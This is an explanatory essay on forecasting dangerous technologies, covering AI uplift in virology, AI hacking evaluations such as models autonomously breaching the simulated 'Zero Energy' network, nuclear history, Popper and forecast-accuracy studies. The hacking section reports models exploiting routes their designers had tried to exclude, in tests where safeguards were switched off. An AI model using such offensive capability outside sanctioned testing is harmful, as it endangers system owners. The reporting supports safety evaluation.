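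The main question was how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert said 0.3 per cent. The researchers then asked how each of thirteen possible AI capabilities would change the answer. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. If AI could do that, the median expert put the risk at 1.5 per cent, five times as high.

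The participants also estimated when each of these things would happen. Most of the experts' answers fell between 2030 and 2040, and most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a test with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio showed that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably passed a second of the thirteen thresholds.

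These experts had imagined the capability and thought it dangerous. They were wrong only about the date, but a government that planned around their answers would have expected five more years.

This does not show that the true risk is now 1.5 per cent, because the experts had to imagine AI reaching the threshold by early 2026, which most of them thought unlikely. Someone who imagines such fast progress may also assume that AI has become better at much else, and raise the estimate for that reason. The test also measures knowledge, and an attacker would need practical skill as well.

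A later experiment measured something closer to practical skill. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt three core tasks related to reconstructing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the language models of summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters beforehand how many novices would complete all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

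| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With groups this size, the results mean that about five people succeeded without AI and about four with it. These numbers are too small to show whether AI helped a little, had no effect or hindered people, but they are strong evidence against the median forecast, which implied that about 21 people in the AI group would succeed.

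The virologists did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, although the groups of forecasters were too small to rank with confidence. When the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They said they would raise it to 0.7 per cent if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

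Experts expected AI to take much longer than it did to pass a difficult examination, then overestimated what beginners could do with it. Practical difficulty had defeated Aum Shinrikyo too. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it does not establish a lasting limit. That December, MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reported that leading models far surpassed PhD-level experts in parts of chemistry and biology.

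### Hacking before and after April 2026

AI models' hacking skills have been measured better than their virology skills, because the British government's AI Security Institute has tested models for hacking since 2023. The institute wrote in April 2026 that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner tasks. A sign of rapid progress came in 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the year's hardest hacking competitions, ahead of 93 per cent of the human entrants. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes another notable jump in February 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

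On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. It gave access to firms such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could fix their software before similar models became widely available. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that the model's ability to turn software flaws into working attacks was a "step-change" and a main reason for the restriction.

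*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and that its hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently. The same abilities make a model better at repairing software, so they are directly dual-use. A company can therefore produce a dangerous capability while aiming at an ordinary commercial one. Within weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level in the institute's tests, and The Decoder reports that the institute regarded the skill as a by-product of broader progress.

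How far Mythos Preview departed from expectations depends on what is measured. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of them on exploiting known flaws, and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. The trend alone would have predicted such a score around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

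Epoch AI found it much harder to tell whether Mythos Preview was better at discovering flaws in the first place. At 21 large organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so people were also searching much harder. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had already used other AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

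The AI Security Institute instead measures the time a human expert would need for the hardest tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this time was doubling every 8 months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. By February 2026 the institute had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but it is uncertain by how much, because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models completed nearly all of those.

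*Claude Mythos #3* argues that the model fit the existing trend, given its greater size and the time that had passed. On this view, the surprise was that companies could again make models much larger. That may well be right, but even a forecaster who knew exactly how size affects skill would have got the date wrong without knowing how large the model would be.

### The test that was supposed to last

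The institute's ordinary tests were becoming too easy, so it also built simulated company networks and had models try to break into them without human help.

| Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: small, weakly defended | Mythos Preview, as first tested in April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: unsolved until Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
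| Zero Energy: well secured, reported December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The designers of the earlier networks had left a way in for the models to find, but they left none in Zero Energy. It took five months to design, build and secure, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra had needed 42.6 hours and $429. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

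His remark is informative because few people outside the AI companies had better evidence. The institute's trend estimates had failed twice in a year. It had built something harder in response, and still overestimated how long that would last.

The result has limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. In separate tests on real software and hardware, described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 per cent. Neither model solved any in the hardest group.

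Vinding judged the range of human skill in chess to be wide because computers took forty years to cross it. In hacking, models took less than three years to go from struggling with beginners' tasks to breaking into a professionally secured network. The slow progress of chess computers was evidently a poor guide to the pace elsewhere, although the two fields are not strictly comparable and the best human hackers may still be ahead on the hardest problems.

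Zero Energy also bears slightly on the chimpanzee argument. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models found and exploited routes that nobody had deliberately put there and that the system's designers had tried to exclude. People could understand afterwards what had happened, which fits Vinding's view, but they had not foreseen it.

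### The category and the date

People had thought of all these skills in advance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's plan for handling dangerous capabilities, listed cybersecurity and biological threats among the risks to track when it first appeared in December 2023. Anthropic had a similar policy, and both companies were testing for these skills before they became alarming. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out, OpenAI could place it in an existing "Critical" category of cyber risk.

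People misjudged the date and the size of the jump. Even official descriptions lagged. *5 Takes on Mythos* notes that the International AI Safety Report discussed AI hacking largely as a hypothetical danger in 2025 and discussed real incidents in 2026. The capability was also briefly hidden, since Anthropic's staff knew from internal testing what Mythos Preview could do before the public had heard of it.

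Having the right category on the list gave Anthropic grounds for restricting the model and gave the institute something to measure. But nobody could work out from the list how quickly to repair software, because that depended on the part of the forecast that failed.

The record so far therefore contains no clear example of a dangerous AI capability that nobody had foreseen. This is weaker evidence against such capabilities than it seems, because researchers test for the dangers they have already named. People would probably discover an unforeseen capability through an accident, through misuse, or by chance while studying something else.

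### How far the nuclear comparison reaches

Writers on AI policy turn to nuclear history more than to any of the other cases. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. These works point out that both technologies are dual use, came out of scientific breakthroughs, matter greatly to national power and could cause global harm. They also list differences. Governments controlled nuclear technology from early on, while private companies lead in AI. Inspectors can look for uranium, but software is easy to copy and hard to detect. Hiroshima convinced nearly everyone that atomic bombs were dangerous, but no event has produced similar agreement about AI.

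Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful despite these differences, because it can also show which policies would fail for AI. One example is the American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead, so rivals might reject an AI agreement that appears to preserve one country's lead. In another example, Ord concluded from his study of the atomic bomb that even wartime secrecy would leave competitors close behind, and that nobody should put off work on AI safety in the hope of a long lead. The few weeks between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are consistent with competitors staying close behind, though neither company worked under anything like wartime security.

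For forecasting, a bigger weakness in the comparison than the political differences is that nobody has a theory of when a language model will become able to break into a network. Once physicists knew about fission, they could calculate from theory whether a bomb would work. Frisch and Peierls badly underestimated the critical mass but were still right about the main question. AI forecasters have to rely on trends and judgement. The simplest objection is that nuclear weapons are a single case, as Hatz also mentions, so their history can show that something is possible but not how often it happens.

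Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly disagree about history, and that technical knowledge cannot settle the matter. Anyone who predicts a transformation, they write, has to believe that intelligence is possible outside biology and that we could recognise it, that the distant past is a guide to the future, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Sceptics must also make assumptions about these questions.

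They give examples of how badly such assumptions can fail. The historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling, and by 1909 he was predicting that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Theodore Modis, who believes growth always levels off, fitted a curve to internet use and expected it to stabilise at around 72 per cent. In the United States it is now about 92 per cent and still rising.

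Their criticism is strongest against people who call the transformation certain. It is weaker against people who give it a one in ten chance. As Rabi told Fermi, such a chance is not remote if we may die of it. The criticism also doesn't affect the hacking results, because whether a model got into a network doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about history or the nature of intelligence.

Some of the economists whom Fisher and Severini cite offer a more practical reason for doubt. They expect AI to improve much more slowly at tasks without a clear measure of success, such as management, than at tasks with one. Hacking and examinations have clear measures, so the early surprises came where these economists would expect them. Novices' laboratory work also has a clear measure, but it requires physical skill that a language model can only describe. If the economists are right, the speed of progress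 in hacking will be a misleading guide to progress in many other dangerous activities.

Fisher and Severini add that believing transformative AI is inevitable can bring it about, because companies and governments that expect somebody to build it will race to be first. Britain and the United States raced to build an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would get one, although the German programme never came close to producing one.

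## Why some capabilities were harder to foresee than others

The table below compares the six cases. Farming has two rows because the first crops and synthetic fertiliser came about so differently. Many of the intervals are approximate because they depend on what counts as an idea or as large-scale use.

| Case | How long the idea came first | Kind of failure | From proof of possibility to large-scale use | What warnings changed |
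|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone tools and fire | No known idea of their eventual power | Unconceived; effects of hunting misjudged | Hundreds of thousands of years | No known warnings |
| First crops | Perhaps 11,000 years for sowing; no known idea of cities or epidemics | Consequences unconceived | Thousands of years | No known warnings |
| Synthetic fertiliser | 15 years | Mostly foreseen; scale and pollution misjudged | 4 years to the first factory, decades to worldwide use | Crookes may have encouraged chemists |
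| Aircraft | Centuries | Doubted, then misjudged | Under 15 years | A ban on bombing lapsed; fear of bombing led to shelters and evacuation |
| Nuclear weapons | 31 years from Wells's novel | Doubted, then hidden; some effects misjudged | Under 7 years from the discovery of fission | Fear of a German bomb led to an American one |
| Biological weapons | About 45 years from Wells's story to Japan's attacks | Doubted, then hidden | About 60 years from germ theory | Treaties did not stop Japan or the Soviet Union; the warning about mirror life has changed research plans |
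| AI skill in virology and hacking | One to three years on OpenAI's list of risks; much longer as a general idea | Date misjudged; hacking briefly hidden | Too early to say; a rival matched Anthropic's hacking model within weeks | Anthropic restricted its model |

The age of an idea was a poor guide to how soon it would work. People imagined flying for centuries before they could do it, but they built atomic bombs 31 years after H. G. Wells named them. These gaps probably make people look more farsighted than they were. Wells also wrote about time travel and invisibility, and anyone who searches enough old novels will find some inventions that came true. If an idea counts only when it comes with a workable mechanism, the atomic bomb was foreseen 12 years ahead, from Szilard's idea of a chain reaction to Hiroshima.

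Even so, none of the documented cases was wholly unconceived. The clear examples are prehistoric, and they mostly concern what a capability led to.

Biological weapons took much longer than nuclear weapons to go from proof to use, although the science behind them was older, so this delay did not simply shorten over time. Governments spent far more on the atomic bomb, and physicists could calculate much of what it would do. Nobody had a comparable theory for predicting how a disease would behave as a weapon.

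Warnings worked best when the people who heard them had little to lose and could act without waiting for rivals. Biologists could give up trying to create mirror bacteria and still study mirror molecules. The countries that had airships in 1907, however, would have had to give up a weapon that their neighbours might keep.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought there was a logical limit to this kind of foresight. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued against what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws that people can use to predict its course. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the three steps at the core of the argument in the book's preface.

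1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper concluded that there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics. His argument relied on the claim that we cannot scientifically predict the growth of scientific knowledge. He supported this claim by observing that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow", since anyone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it. He admitted this was not a proof, and offered a more formal argument that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results.

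McDonough illustrates the reasoning with the economist Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would cause mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food. Ehrlich had less excuse when he made a similar forecast in 1968, because the new wheat already existed.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that step 2 is true only by definition. Suppose a professor tells students that they won't know the answers to some exam questions, because nobody can know an answer they don't know. The reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions they can't answer. Popper likewise defines future knowledge as knowledge we lack, which leaves open how much of it there will be and how much it will matter. The article accepts that unforeseen knowledge will probably shape history, but it bases this on past evidence.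 The objection seems right, and it means that the case for expecting surprises rests on histories like those in the table, with all their selection problems.

The article mentions a second reply, that people can sometimes foresee a discovery in outline. Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to make a set. Crookes and Szilard did better. Each described what a missing discovery would have to do, precisely enough for someone to recognise it when it came. Crookes wanted a cheap way to fix nitrogen from the air, and Szilard wanted an element that gave off two neutrons when it absorbed one.

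Popper's position can accommodate forecasts like Szilard's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he distinguished conditional predictions (if X happens, Y will) from prophecies (Y will happen), and thought science mostly makes conditional predictions. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses only because the solar system, unlike human society, is isolated and repeats itself. Szilard predicted that if a suitable element existed, a large enough lump of it would sustain a chain reaction. He could not say whether one existed, and he had stopped looking before he heard of fission.

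Popper's argument is therefore most convincing for discoveries that answer no existing question. Nobody before Röntgen was looking for rays that pass through flesh. Popper also warned that a trend, unlike a law, can change when the conditions behind it change, and this applies to forecasts of AI. The AI Security Institute extrapolated how fast AI models' hacking skill was growing, and new models exceeded its estimate twice.

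### New capabilities from old parts

Popper's argument treats all new knowledge alike, but some inventions need much less of it than others. The economist W. Brian Arthur argues in *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?* that people always make new technologies out of existing ones. Lee de Forest was only trying to detect radio signals better when he invented the triode, a kind of vacuum tube. In 1911 and 1912 several engineers combined it with standard circuit parts to make an amplifier. A slightly different combination produced pure radio waves, which led to broadcasting, and engineers later used the same tube as a switch in early computers. Arthur counts even penicillin as a combination, because turning a mould into a medicine required existing methods of isolating and purifying its active substance.

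The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for whatever is one step away from what now exists. In *Kauffman's Law* (2004) he defines it for chemistry as the new molecules that can form from existing ones, and suggests that technology advances in the same way. His example in *The Open Universe* (2009) is the swim bladder, an organ that keeps a fish from sinking or rising. He says it evolved from the lungs of earlier fish, so it was one step away once those fish existed, but many steps away when all life was single-celled.

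Inventors can also bring distant possibilities closer. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) points out that once people can treat a complicated combination as a single component, anything that uses it takes fewer steps. The petrol engine took decades to develop, but the Wright brothers could treat it as a single part of their aeroplane.

The number of possible combinations grows very quickly. Suppose someone has n different parts. Each is either in a combination or out of it, which gives 2ⁿ selections. One selection contains nothing and n contain a single part, so the number of combinations of two or more parts is

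2ⁿ − n − 1.

Three parts, such as a stone point, a shaft and some tar, allow 4 combinations of two or more. Ten parts allow 1,013 and twenty allow 1,048,555. A person who considered one combination a second would need 17 minutes for ten parts, 12 days for twenty, and about 35,000 years for forty. These counts exclude the different ways of arranging the same parts. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) applies a model of this general kind to human technology, which grew more complex extremely slowly for a very long time after the first stone tools, when people had few parts to combine.

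### Most combinations are useless

The obvious objection is that almost none of these combinations are worth having. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, which gives "chicken ice cream" as an example of a bad one, allows for this by supposing that only 1 per cent of pairs are viable. It starts with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs and so 49 useful new ideas. Repeating the calculation for five rounds, and counting only pairs that nobody has tried, gives these figures:

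| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | Useful new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |

Growth is slow at first and then explosive, even though 99 per cent of the pairs of ideas are worthless. But it becomes explosive only if somebody tests every pair. If researchers could test only 5,000 pairs a round, they would add about 50 useful ideas each round, however many pairs they left untested. The number of people and machines available to test ideas may therefore matter more than the number of ideas.

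Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, studied the same problem by simulating invention. Their program began with one simple logic circuit, the kind used to build computers. At each step it wired together 2 to 12 existing circuits at random. If the new circuit met a need on a preset list better than earlier circuits had, or with fewer components, the program kept it and could use it as a part in later circuits.

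In one version, the program produced, within 64,000 steps, a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. There are more than 10^177,554 possible functions with the same number of inputs and outputs, so blind search would almost certainly never have found this one. The program succeeded because simpler circuits were already useful, so they were kept and became parts of more complex ones. When Arthur and Polak removed one intermediate need from the list, a circuit that adds two digits and a carried digit, the program failed to produce even a two-digit adder in a million steps.

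Useless combinations reduce the number of surprises, but they don't make useful combinations easier to predict. To foresee a distant invention, a forecaster would have to foresee the simpler inventions that lead to it, which people usually make for other reasons.

The simulation probably makes forecasting look easier than it is, because Arthur and Polak wrote the list of needs themselves. Outside the simulation, people keep finding new uses for things. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) argues that no procedure could list all the uses of a screwdriver, because their number is indefinite and they have no natural order. Kauffman concludes that we cannot assign probabilities to similar developments in living things, because we do not know the full range of possibilities. Applying this conclusion to forecasting in general would go too far, because a forecaster who cannot list every future weapon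 can still estimate the chance that some new weapon will kill a million people by a given date.

### New phenomena and natural clues

In *Does Technology Evolve?* (2009), Arthur adds that besides combining existing parts, people sometimes harness a newly discovered phenomenon, which then becomes a part for further inventions. The aeroplane was mainly a new combination of familiar things, so someone who worked through the known parts in 1901 might have arrived at it. The atomic bomb depended on fission, which no list of known parts in 1928 would have included.

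Nature sometimes provides a clue to a phenomenon before anyone understands it. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, epidemics showed what microbes could do, and human brains show that matter can think. Even nuclear energy had a visible example in the Sun. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) recalls writing on Twitter that a superintelligence in 1800 could not have reached nuclear weapons by thought alone. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the Sun was enough to make very large explosions a serious possibility, because nobody could explain what powered it. According to Branwen, Newton had resorted to supposing, a century before 1800, that angels pushed comets into the Sun.

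Branwen is right that the Sun was a clue, but it showed only that a huge source of energy existed. It gave people no reason to think they could release such energy on Earth, let alone from a lump of metal they could carry. The first farmers had even fewer clues to what farming would lead to, since nothing around them resembled a city.

Some capabilities can be discovered without new observations. Nielsen gives the example of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. It was implicit in existing ideas about computation before anyone noticed it. He expects superintelligent AI to be best at finding capabilities like this, in fields that already have very accurate theories. It would still need experiments in medicine, because nobody could deduce from physics alone how the human body happens to work.

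### Forecasts that change the outcome

People also react to forecasts, which makes forecasting harder even for someone who has the right parts, phenomena and clues. Popper called this the Oedipus effect. In the Greek story, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father, and his parents' efforts to prevent it help bring it about. Popper thought for a time that the effect separated the social sciences from the natural ones, but later decided that expectations play a role in biology too. *Popper and the Oedipus effect* argues that he never resolved the inconsistencies the effect created in his philosophy.

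A forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. Marx predicted that workers would overthrow capitalism, and McDonough suggests that Marx's books helped capitalists prevent this by showing them faults in the system that they could correct. That may be part of the explanation, but trade unions and the spread of the vote also pushed governments towards reform, and it is hard to know how much Marx's readers contributed.

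Both effects appear among the six cases. Fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb led the Allies to build one. Crookes hoped his warning would prevent what it forecast. The British forecast of air-raid deaths changed behaviour, but not nearly enough to explain its error. Anyone who claims that a warning proved false because people listened has to show that the response was early and large enough to prevent the outcome.

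A forecaster can sometimes allow for how people will react to a forecast. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 30 per cent if nobody publishes a forecast, and falls by half a percentage point for every point in the published figure. If the forecaster publishes 30 per cent, the true chance falls to 15 per cent. If the forecaster publishes 20 per cent, the true chance falls to 30 − 10 = 20 per cent, and the forecast is correct. This works only if the forecaster knows how people will respond, which is often as hard to predict as the disaster.

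### Nielsen's persuasion paradoxes

Nielsen describes three related difficulties in arguing about whether superintelligent AI could end humanity. He calls them persuasion paradoxes.

- The most direct way to show that a catastrophe is possible is to describe in detail how to cause one, but a detailed description makes the catastrophe more likely.
- A sufficiently strong argument that a catastrophe is coming will probably lead people to prevent it.
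- Any route to catastrophe that people can describe in detail did not need superhuman intelligence to find.

Sharing details about a threat can be dangerous, but people can often explain the threat without giving instructions, as the scientists who warned about mirror life did. Experts can also examine sensitive details in private, although outsiders then have to trust them.

Nielsen illustrates how a strong argument can prevent a disaster by imagining that somebody had published convincing proof around 1940 that nuclear weapons would set fire to the atmosphere. Governments would then have been much less likely to build them. But in his later essay he notes that Szilard and Einstein actually approached Roosevelt with detailed, persuasive claims about which materials would split and how the reaction would grow, and the government eventually built the weapon. When a danger is also a source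 of power, a good argument that it is real may lead people to try to acquire it before others do.

The danger from superhuman intelligence is hard to argue for. If someone describes a specific way AI might defeat humanity, a critic can answer that people could do the same thing or would know how to stop it. If they give no specifics, the critic can call the worry vague. Nielsen quotes the novelist Vernor Vinge, who described "an opaque wall across the future" that made it hard to write about minds greater than ours. Nielsen adds that people can see partly through it, since even a superintelligence could not break the laws of physics.

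Finding something is also usually harder than understanding it afterwards, as with the models' routes through the Zero Energy network. A danger may not require a superhuman mind, even if people cannot yet describe it. Nobody could have imagined fission in 1928, and ordinary chemists found it ten years later.

Nielsen says his paradoxes hinder both sides. When somebody warns of a meteor strike or a natural pandemic, it is reasonable to ask for a concrete scenario and to become more sceptical if there isn't one. He thinks the same request has less force here, because people have good reasons for not providing the scenario. His point is fair, but a lack of detail isn't evidence for a danger either, so the worry needs other support.

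### Whether anyone could test the claim

One example would prove the claim that there are dangers nobody has thought of, but no amount of searching could disprove it, because the search could always have missed one. Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out, and he criticised Marxists for explaining away each failed prediction. By that standard, the claim on its own is not scientific, though it could still be true.

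Something that has never formed in nature may still be possible to make. Nielsen discusses ice-nine, a fictional form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that turns any water it touches into more of itself and freezes the oceans. A common reply is that if such ice were possible, it would have formed by chance long ago. Frisch made a similar argument about uranium, and Nielsen sees the same gap in both. The oceans' survival is good evidence that ice-nine will not soon appear by accident, but a chemist might be able to make a fairly simple arrangement of molecules that is too unlikely ever to form by chance.

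Adding a date and a list of known risks would make the claim specific enough to test. Someone might predict, for instance, that by 2050 a capability missing from every risk catalogue published before 2027 will have killed at least 100,000 people. The forecaster would have to settle in advance how closely a catalogue entry must match the capability, because entries can be as broad as "engineered pandemic" or even "something unforeseen", which would match anything. If several such predictions failed, that would be a reason to worry less, although the test could not cover extinction because nobody would be alive to check the result.

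## How good technology forecasts have been, and whether the famous failures are typical

The case for expecting unforeseen powers relies heavily on stories of experts who were wrong. Such stories can show that experts sometimes fail badly, but not how often. Several researchers have counted how many old forecasts came true, which is a better way to find out whether Newcomb and Rutherford were typical.

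### Confident denials and the missing fire alarm

In *The Precipice*, Ord concludes from the famous failures that an eminent scientist's confident dismissal of a technology is a reason to be sceptical of it, but not a reason "to bet our lives against it". Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He predicts that no sign that AGI is close will convince everyone before somebody has built it.

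He calls such a sign a fire alarm and explains the idea with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had students fill in questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke. When a student sat with two actors who ignored it, only one in ten did. In five of the eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported it. Yudkowsky argues that this happens because people look at one another to judge whether there is an emergency, while all trying to appear calm. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it lets everyone leave without feeling foolish.

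He expects many signs that AGI is approaching, but none that everyone will recognize as a warning. Researchers tend to judge how far off an invention is by how hard it seems with the tools they have, and work at the frontier always seems hard. They can therefore say "fifty years" whether the invention is fifty years away or only two, as it was when Wilbur Wright said it about flight.

AI has so far developed much as he expected. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists feats that people once proposed as signs that AGI was close, including winning at chess and Go, passing the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a person's), creating art and driving cars. Machines have now done all of these, but there was never wide agreement that any of them meant AGI was near. Argument does not easily produce agreement either. In the tournament described in *Subjective-probability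 forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters spent four months discussing threats to humanity, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

Chess may have been a bad test, though, and people did act on early warnings about other technologies. Officials in Germany and Britain acted on the French neutron estimate of April 1939, six years before Hiroshima, and biologists began giving up work on mirror bacteria while the organisms were still at least a decade away. Not everyone agreed in either case, but enough people did to prompt action. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason not to wait for a consensus, but it doesn't show that useful warnings never come.

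### Ten failures in a thousand

Aird's main objection in *Failures in technology forecasting?* is about how Ord and Yudkowsky found their examples. Between them they use four: Rutherford, Fermi, nuclear engineering in general, and the Wright brothers. Suppose experts have made 1,000 confident forecasts about technology. If 99 per cent were right, there would be 10 failures, and if only 1 per cent were right, there would be 990. A writer looking for four failures would find them in either case, so the examples are very weak evidence of whether the experts' record is excellent or dreadful.

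Four failures would be much better evidence if the forecasts had been chosen at random. If experts were wrong 99 per cent of the time, the chance that all four forecasts would be wrong would be 0.99⁴, or about 96 per cent. If they were wrong 1 per cent of the time, it would be 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million.

Aird also notices that Ord, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Stuart Russell all use the same few cases. The three may have borrowed these from one another, but he suggests that clear examples might also be hard to find, though he had not searched for more. Newcomb's essays on flight, which Aird does not discuss, are a clear and well-documented failure.

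Even rare failures can matter when the stakes are extreme. Suppose a society dismisses twenty dangers because of confident denials, each with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one denial is wrong is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. That would be alarming if each danger could end civilisation. Aird agrees with Ord's conclusion and objects only to the weight Ord puts on the anecdotes.

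This reply still depends on the error rate. If only one confident denial in 100,000 is wrong, the same calculation gives a chance of 0.02 per cent. We cannot tell from anecdotes which figure is closer to the truth.

### Counting the hits and misses

Four studies have checked large sets of technology forecasts. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright 2002) checked 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" to arrive by 2000. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues 2013) looked at what makes a forecast more likely to be right. Carie Mullins, a member of that team, extended the work to long-range forecasts about population, the economy and other subjects in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies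 for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti 2018) checked statements about the armies of 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel.

| Study | Forecasts checked | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 | Average rating of "okay" or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Event came within 30% of the forecast period either side of the predicted date | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
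| Mullins | 435, all for 10 years or more ahead | Same as Fye and colleagues | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | System built and tested, on sale or in use by 2020, with part marks | 76% |

The scoring rules explain some of the spread. Suppose somebody forecast in 1996 that an army would have a certain weapon in 2020. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30 per cent of those 24 years, or about 7 years, so the weapon had to appear between about 2013 and 2027. If it appeared in 2008, they would have counted the forecast as a failure, but Kott and Perconti would have counted it as a success. Both rules are reasonable, because an investor may lose money if a product arrives ten years early or late, whereas an army mainly wants to know what it might face by a given date.

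Kott and Perconti were generous in other ways. They turned cautious statements, such as that a technology might exist if research went well, into plain predictions that it would exist. This made the statements easier to mark but removed the forecasters' doubts. Their ten judges, senior scientists employed by the US Army, could give part marks when a technology did only some of what the forecaster had described. The judges made their assessments about two years before 2020. The 76 per cent is probably closer to the share of forecasts that were broadly right than to the share that were right in detail.

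Across these sets of forecasts, computing was easier to forecast than most other things. Albright's judges accepted about 80 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication, and half or fewer in every other field. They accepted the predictions of cheap worldwide communication and of computers throughout business, and rejected those of months-long human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Kott and Perconti's forecasters averaged 87 per cent on sensors, communications and command systems, against 65 per cent on weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright suggests that the falling cost and growing power of computers were already visible in 1967, so forecasters had a steady trend to extend.

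The studies disagree about whether forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply beyond 10 years. Mullins found success rates of 34 per cent for forecasts 10 years ahead, 33 per cent for 11 to 20 years, and 36 per cent for longer periods. But the rule for counting a success allows an error of 3 years on a 10-year forecast and 9 years on a 30-year one, so errors can grow with time even when the success rate stays steady.

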